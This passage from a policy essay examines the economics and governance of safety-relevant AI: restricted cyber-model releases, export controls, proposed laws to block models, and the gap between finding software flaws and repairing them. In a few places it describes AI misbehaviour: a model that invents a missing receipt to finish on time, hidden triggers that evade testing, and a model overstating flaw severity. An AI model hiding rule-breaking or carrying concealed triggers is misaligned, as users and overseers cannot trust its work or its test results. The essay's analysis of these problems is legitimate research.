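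Like the rule Guerreiro and colleagues proposed, the process started with a small release, followed by a decision on a larger one. The main difference was that officials published no standard for passing. Companies had little to prepare for because they could not tell in advance how long the limited stage would last or which test results would end it.

### Later limits by Google and OpenAI

Google restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of a smaller Gemini model specialised in finding and repairing software flaws, because it is dual-use. Google DeepMind (2026) said that limited access would give defenders a head start. Google was already using the model on the software behind Chrome, Android and YouTube, but it published no price or selection criteria at launch, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. Google probably lost less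 money from its restriction than Anthropic did from its own, because Google restricted only a specialised tool and kept selling its general models.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying its next model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. Days later, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that safeguards were blocking their legitimate work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with businesses so that they could repair their systems first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The delay of about a month cost OpenAI sales while it was competing closely with Anthropic, though OpenAI has not said how much it lost.

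### Who benefits from selected access?

Limiting access to selected users gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Even a few early users can help many people, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. This is a good reason to start with the makers of such software, most of whom are large organizations.

That is a weaker reason to leave out small hospitals and water companies, which attackers also target. Google DeepMind's later programme for trusted partners, the *Fairwind Program*, shows how ordinary security conditions can exclude them. It checks applicants' backgrounds and forbids them to share or resell the model. Only an organisation's internal security teams may use the model, and the organisation must keep track of what they do. Applicants apply through their Google Cloud account team. A rural hospital may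 have neither a security team nor a Google Cloud account, though Trump's executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help.

Admitting more users also makes leaks more likely. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use the model, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. A developer can limit the harm from a leak by monitoring users and cutting off those that misuse the model, but monitoring costs money.

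OpenAI offered wider access than Anthropic in April, with several levels of verification that unlock stronger abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic moved closer to this approach on 6 October, when it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. The Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access.

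Small organisations could also benefit without using the model directly. A government could pay a vetted security company to scan hundreds of hospitals, which would protect more organisations while keeping the number of users low. Otherwise, large security companies that receive early access gain an advantage over smaller competitors, and the developer gains some influence over who succeeds in another industry.

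### Restrictions between countries

The order against Fable 5 was an export control on a finished model. US controls on AI chips apply earlier, by limiting the computing power Chinese labs can use to build a model. The government has justified them mainly as a way to keep advanced computing from China's armed forces. Transformer adds that Chinese labs have worse safety practices and tend to publish their models' parameters, which could give dangerous capabilities to criminals and terrorists.

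The chip shortage appears serious. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in leaked comments to investors that training a leading model would take 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips, but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Transformer accepts this but argues that a delay of a few years could be decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development. A funder who expects slower progress should find the controls less attractive.

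Chinese labs have also rented chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

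China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas. Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

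The exemptions only partly fit that aim. Letting foreigners use a model through a website makes sense, because the company can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Simpler licensing for open-source models is harder to explain on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Unless officials refuse licences for the riskiest open-source releases, the draft would do more to keep valuable technology in China than to keep dangerous models from criminals.

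### A legal power to block models

Although Anthropic opposed the order against Fable 5, it said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for the leading labs, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would also make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

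Control over training matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the government some of this control. According to Transformer, it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither the president nor any other agency would have this power, so under such a law the White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 could not have suspended it themselves.

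David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve their own interests, a danger that Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge. If assessments and evaluators cost a lab $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion, but half of revenue for a lab with $100 million. Leading labs could also lobby officials to block a competitor's model. Sacks had earlier accused them of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition, after Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, predicted that officials would create legal risks for users of Chinese open models. Ball said this was a forecast, not a strategy.

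The Frontier Act addresses the point about cost by dividing developers into three tiers and putting the heaviest duties on the largest. Amodei's waiting period would also apply first to the leading labs, including Anthropic. But if it slowed them all equally, it would protect whichever lab is ahead.

The best reply to Sacks is that the government already restricts models, with fewer protections against favouritism than a law could provide. In June, officials approved OpenAI's customers one by one without publishing any criteria. A well-written law could require officials to publish the test a model must pass, give written reasons for blocking it, and defend the decision in court. It could also bar companies from helping to judge their competitors' models. Without those protections, Amodei's proposal would give officials a stronger version of the power they used against his own company.

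## How these decisions differ from funding other AI skills

A company deciding whether to build a better translation tool can compare what customers will pay with what the tool will cost, and it rarely has to discuss with the White House who may buy it. Decisions about customer service and routine coding tools are much the same. Decisions about safety-relevant capabilities also depend on people who never buy the product, on what rivals are doing, and on harm that may be impossible to undo.

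### Six questions for a funder

| Question | Customer service, translation, routine coding | Safety-relevant capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Customers | Customers for some of it; otherwise labs, charities and governments |
| How much of the benefit does the funder keep? | Usually a large share | Often a small share |
| Can the funder measure success? | Usually, and quickly | Only in part |
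| Can people reverse a mistake? | Usually | Sometimes not |
| Does a rival's progress change the value? | Yes, through lost sales | Yes, and it can also change the danger to everyone |
| Can a government tax or regulate the gains later? | Usually | Often with difficulty |

These are tendencies, since a bad translation of a medicine label can also kill someone.

Businesses readily pay for ordinary AI skills. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 180 technology executives at large US companies, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. Technology companies also rely on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which unpaid workers often maintain, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. But these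 workers have no budget for security checks, so Anthropic scans some of their code for free and covers the cost from an internal fund, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

A hotel chain that pays to translate its website keeps the extra bookings, but a company that pays to find a security flaw shares the benefit with everyone else who relies on the same software. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source security library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reported that an attacker could have used the flaw to host a fake bank website that looked genuine. If one bank had paid to find it, the repair would have protected every other bank's customers too.

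A company can easily see when a chatbot has settled a complaint without human help, but a team that searches a model for hidden triggers and finds none cannot tell whether none exist. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models classify the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers and found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly. Silva's main subject is the neglect of anti-Black racism in safety research, but the figures also suggest that safety researchers can show an improved test score more easily than a reduction in harm.

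A company whose chatbot wrongly promises a refund can pay it and correct the chatbot, but a researcher who publishes a way to exploit an unpatched software flaw can't take it back from attackers. The software industry therefore usually waits to publish a flaw until 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first.

Competition also influences funding for ordinary AI skills. In *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria says the largest technology companies see AI computing as a market where the winner takes all or most. But when a competitor launches a better hacking model, existing defences get weaker, even for people who use neither company's products, whereas a better translator doesn't make existing translations wrong. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many companies would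 soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.

Taxes are easier to apply to AI skills such as translation than to capabilities that matter for safety. A translation company has accounts and an office, so a government that sets the wrong tax one year can correct it the next. But a criminal who attacks hospitals with a downloaded model reports no revenue to tax and has no licence to revoke. Successful protection is also hard to tax because a prevented attack produces no income. A company with enough power may escape taxes entirely, as in the earlier example of a system that a government could not do without.

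### Data-centre spending and safety's share of research

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet may invest up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In February they had forecast about $650 billion. With Oracle, the total is roughly $800 billion, based on analysts' estimates in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated in June that companies and governments worldwide would put almost $1 trillion into data centres this year.

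The worldwide estimate comes closest to total spending on AI data centres, though the companies have raised their spending plans since June. The $740 billion covers all capital spending by the four companies, but not salaries or electricity. Most of it goes to chips and server sites, and some goes to things such as Amazon's delivery warehouses. None of these totals measures spending on ordinary AI skills alone, because a lab can use the same chips to answer customers, train a model or test it for hidden faults.

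Safety's share of research is easier to estimate from papers than from budgets. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. That share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences because the third had not yet taken place. The count includes work on the dangers of advanced models but excludes work on fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems. It also misses anything researchers did not submit, including work companies keep secret.

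The share depends heavily on the definition and on which papers count. Silva found 6.4% across ten conferences in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) put that year's share at about 12%, using a broader definition whose largest topic was information hazards, such as leaks of private data. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a Georgetown University research group, found only about 2% for 2018 to 2023, despite a very broad definition. ETO counted all English-language articles, not just those at leading conferences, and its data end before much of the recent growth.

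The 8.3% is therefore the best recent figure for leading conferences, and the share of all AI research may well be lower. The figure cannot be converted into dollars, because one paper may need a laptop and another a large training run. Anthropic's 6% for safety work measures computing power inside a single lab. A language model that reads only abstracts also cannot detect when researchers have relabelled capability research as safety research, a practice Ren and colleagues warned about.

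Even an accurate total would not show the large gaps between subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Only nine were about control, or ways to stop a model from causing harm even if it tries to, and three were about biological risks. Some biological research appears in other journals, and researchers have good reasons to keep some of it private. Those reasons are less likely to explain the shortage of papers on control.

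Dedicated safety funders do not account for most of the recent growth. The researchers checked 954 safety papers from 2026 and could link only 150 to a known safety organisation or funder. They may have missed some links, but much of the field now seems to grow through ordinary academic careers. Those careers reward work that conferences will accept, which may not be the work that most reduces danger.

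### Coding sells well and speeds up AI research

A business might buy an AI coding tool to maintain its payroll software, but the lab that sells the tool can use the same skill to build its next model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite this as one reason companies hurry to open data centres, since a stronger model brings in revenue and provides better tools for building its successor. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt US data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value.

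Suppose a lab can improve its coding tool at a cost of 100, and customers will pay 90 for the improvement, which is its full value to them. The lab would lose 10 on sales alone, but the improvement also saves it 40 on its own research, so it gains 30 overall. The lab would not fund a translation improvement with the same cost and sales, because that would not make its research cheaper.

Now suppose the faster research also brings a hacking capability forward by several months, before defenders are ready, and costs outsiders 50. The lab still earns 30 from its investment, but society as a whole loses 20. Society could instead gain if the lab used the time it saved to find faults in its models.

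Restricting AI coding itself would be a mistake, because most customers use it for harmless work. A government could instead restrict how labs use it, as in Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period. During the wait, a lab could in principle keep selling a new model to payroll companies. But the restriction would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to distinguish an engineer repairing the lab's billing system from one improving its training software, and both might be using the same model in the same office.

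### Customers pay for instruction-following

Customers want a model that does what they ask, so labs improve instruction-following without help from a safety fund. For example, a lab that wants to sell the best coding assistant has to make it follow a programmer's instructions precisely. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, expect competition to produce more controllable AI as a by-product. They warn that limiting model size could backfire, because they see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret.

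This argument works less well for hidden triggers, because customers can't demand the removal of a trigger they never see. A funder can therefore ask whether the customer would notice the failure. An accountant soon notices if a model uses last year's tax rates after being told to use this year's, but may not notice that the model finished on time by inventing a missing receipt. The lab loses sales over the first failure, but it loses sales over the second only if somebody discovers it. A grant would therefore add more if it paid for detecting concealed rule-breaking than if it paid for fixing failures that customers already notice.

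Some customers would also pay for less safety. A lab that refuses suspicious requests may lose business to a rival that accepts them, but it is unclear whether more competition makes this worse. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which companies care about both profit and ethics. Stronger competition makes it harder for a scrupulous company to win customers, but it also lowers the profit on each sale. If competition reduces that profit from 20 to 2, the company gives up only 2 instead of 20 when it refuses a sale it thinks is wrong.

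### Finding flaws is cheaper than repairing them

Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models find in open-source software. It cannot repair other people's programs by itself, so each flaw has to be reported to a maintainer, a person who looks after the program. The table combines Anthropic (2026) with the May figures in its first Glasswing update and in Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

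| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's models found about 28 new possible flaws for every additional repair. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired still rose from 6% to 12%. Part of that rise may come from a change in counting, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November count of reports (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

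VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher, counting only 217 repairs, or 0.6% of everything found. By its count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November but only 15 repairs. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and it doubts that the discoveries were as dangerous as the company suggested.

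Both repair counts come from Anthropic's records. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 includes only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. In early September, the two counts were 421 and 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By Anthropic's count, maintainers repaired another 208 flaws in roughly the period when VulnCheck counted 15.

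The larger count is probably the better measure, since a busy maintainer can fix a flaw without answering an email. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic keeps the details of each flaw private until its disclosure period ends. Garrity is right to complain that the records do not reconcile.

Dividing repairs by all 37,966 findings makes the programme look worse than it is, because maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The unreported flaws are still dangerous, since an attacker with a similar model could find them too. The small number of attacks is weak evidence of how serious the flaws were, because Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can repair them before attackers learn about them.

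Anthropic says that human review limits the pace. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not plan to fix. In October the company began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them reports no human has reviewed. Experts tested 97 serious findings from an early version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong.

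Maintainers' experience has been less consistent. An engineer at OpenSSL, a widely used security library, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Anthropic's model also tends to overstate severity. Among flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

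Suppose a volunteer has 20 hours a week and needs one hour to check a report and four hours to repair a flaw. Checking twenty reports would leave no time for repairs. If somebody pays to have the reports checked first and only the real flaws passed on, the volunteer can repair five. In either case, more scanning would not increase the number of repairs.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanner and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws reported this way. Cornelißen stands to gain from this comparison, as does VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. Still, the result fits the example, and Anthropic agrees that checking is the bottleneck.

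Repairs come faster when the owner of the code gets the benefit. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product in public beta that scans a customer's own code and proposes repairs, had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The second figure includes less serious flaws, and there is no total to compare it with. Even so, Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

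Finding flaws also attracts money because a lab can do more of it by using more chips, while repairing them takes the time of people the lab does not employ. In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for an AI model to draft a repair, but a maintainer still has to check that it does not break the program. A government or charity that wants fewer successful attacks would probably achieve more by paying maintainers than by funding another scanner.

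### Is the difference only one of degree?

Economists could object that none of this is new. A vaccinated person protects neighbours who paid nothing for the vaccine. A scientist who discovers a basic principle rarely profits from the products others build on it, and Bryan and Teodoridis treat the resulting underfunding as normal for innovation in general. A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream, and the government can tax the pollution.

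Callander worries that early rules can favour existing technology over safer newcomers. This has a precedent in nuclear power, which, like AI, combined great promise with great danger. In the 1950s, US companies and scientists were studying dozens of reactor types. The government subsidised the industry's liability insurance, but by 1962 its regulator had begun to accept only designs it considered proven. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, the world then settled on light-water reactors, even though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for efficiency or safety.

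The objection is largely right. Every row of the six-question table has a parallel in medicine, science or environmental policy, and governments can borrow remedies from those fields. Grants suit published safety research for the same reason they suit basic science. A charge on harm works when officials can measure the harm, as they can with many pollutants, but works badly otherwise. AI still differs in how closely its useful and dangerous skills are connected, how its faults can escape testing, and how much it helps to build its successor.

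A lab cannot easily remove a model's hacking ability without making it worse at coding, because both come from the same skill. A steelworks, by comparison, can put a filter on its chimney without making worse steel. The difference is partly one of degree, since classifiers like those on Fable 5 act as an imperfect filter.

Testing is a clearer difference. A model with a hidden trigger can pass every test that leaves the trigger out, whereas being in a trial does not change a vaccine's effects. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced their emissions only during official tests, but engineers had written the software to cheat, and investigators could look for it. A lab's training can produce a model with a hidden fault that nobody at the lab intended or knows about.

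The strongest case for treating AI differently from, say, pollution is that AI speeds up its own development. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but an AI model can also write the software, run the experiments and interpret the results. As models take over more of this work, regulators have less time to respond to each new one. Legislation was already slow. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. If a rule takes two years to write and a new generation of models arrives every year, the rule is two generations behind when it takes effect, or four if AI research shortens the interval to six months.
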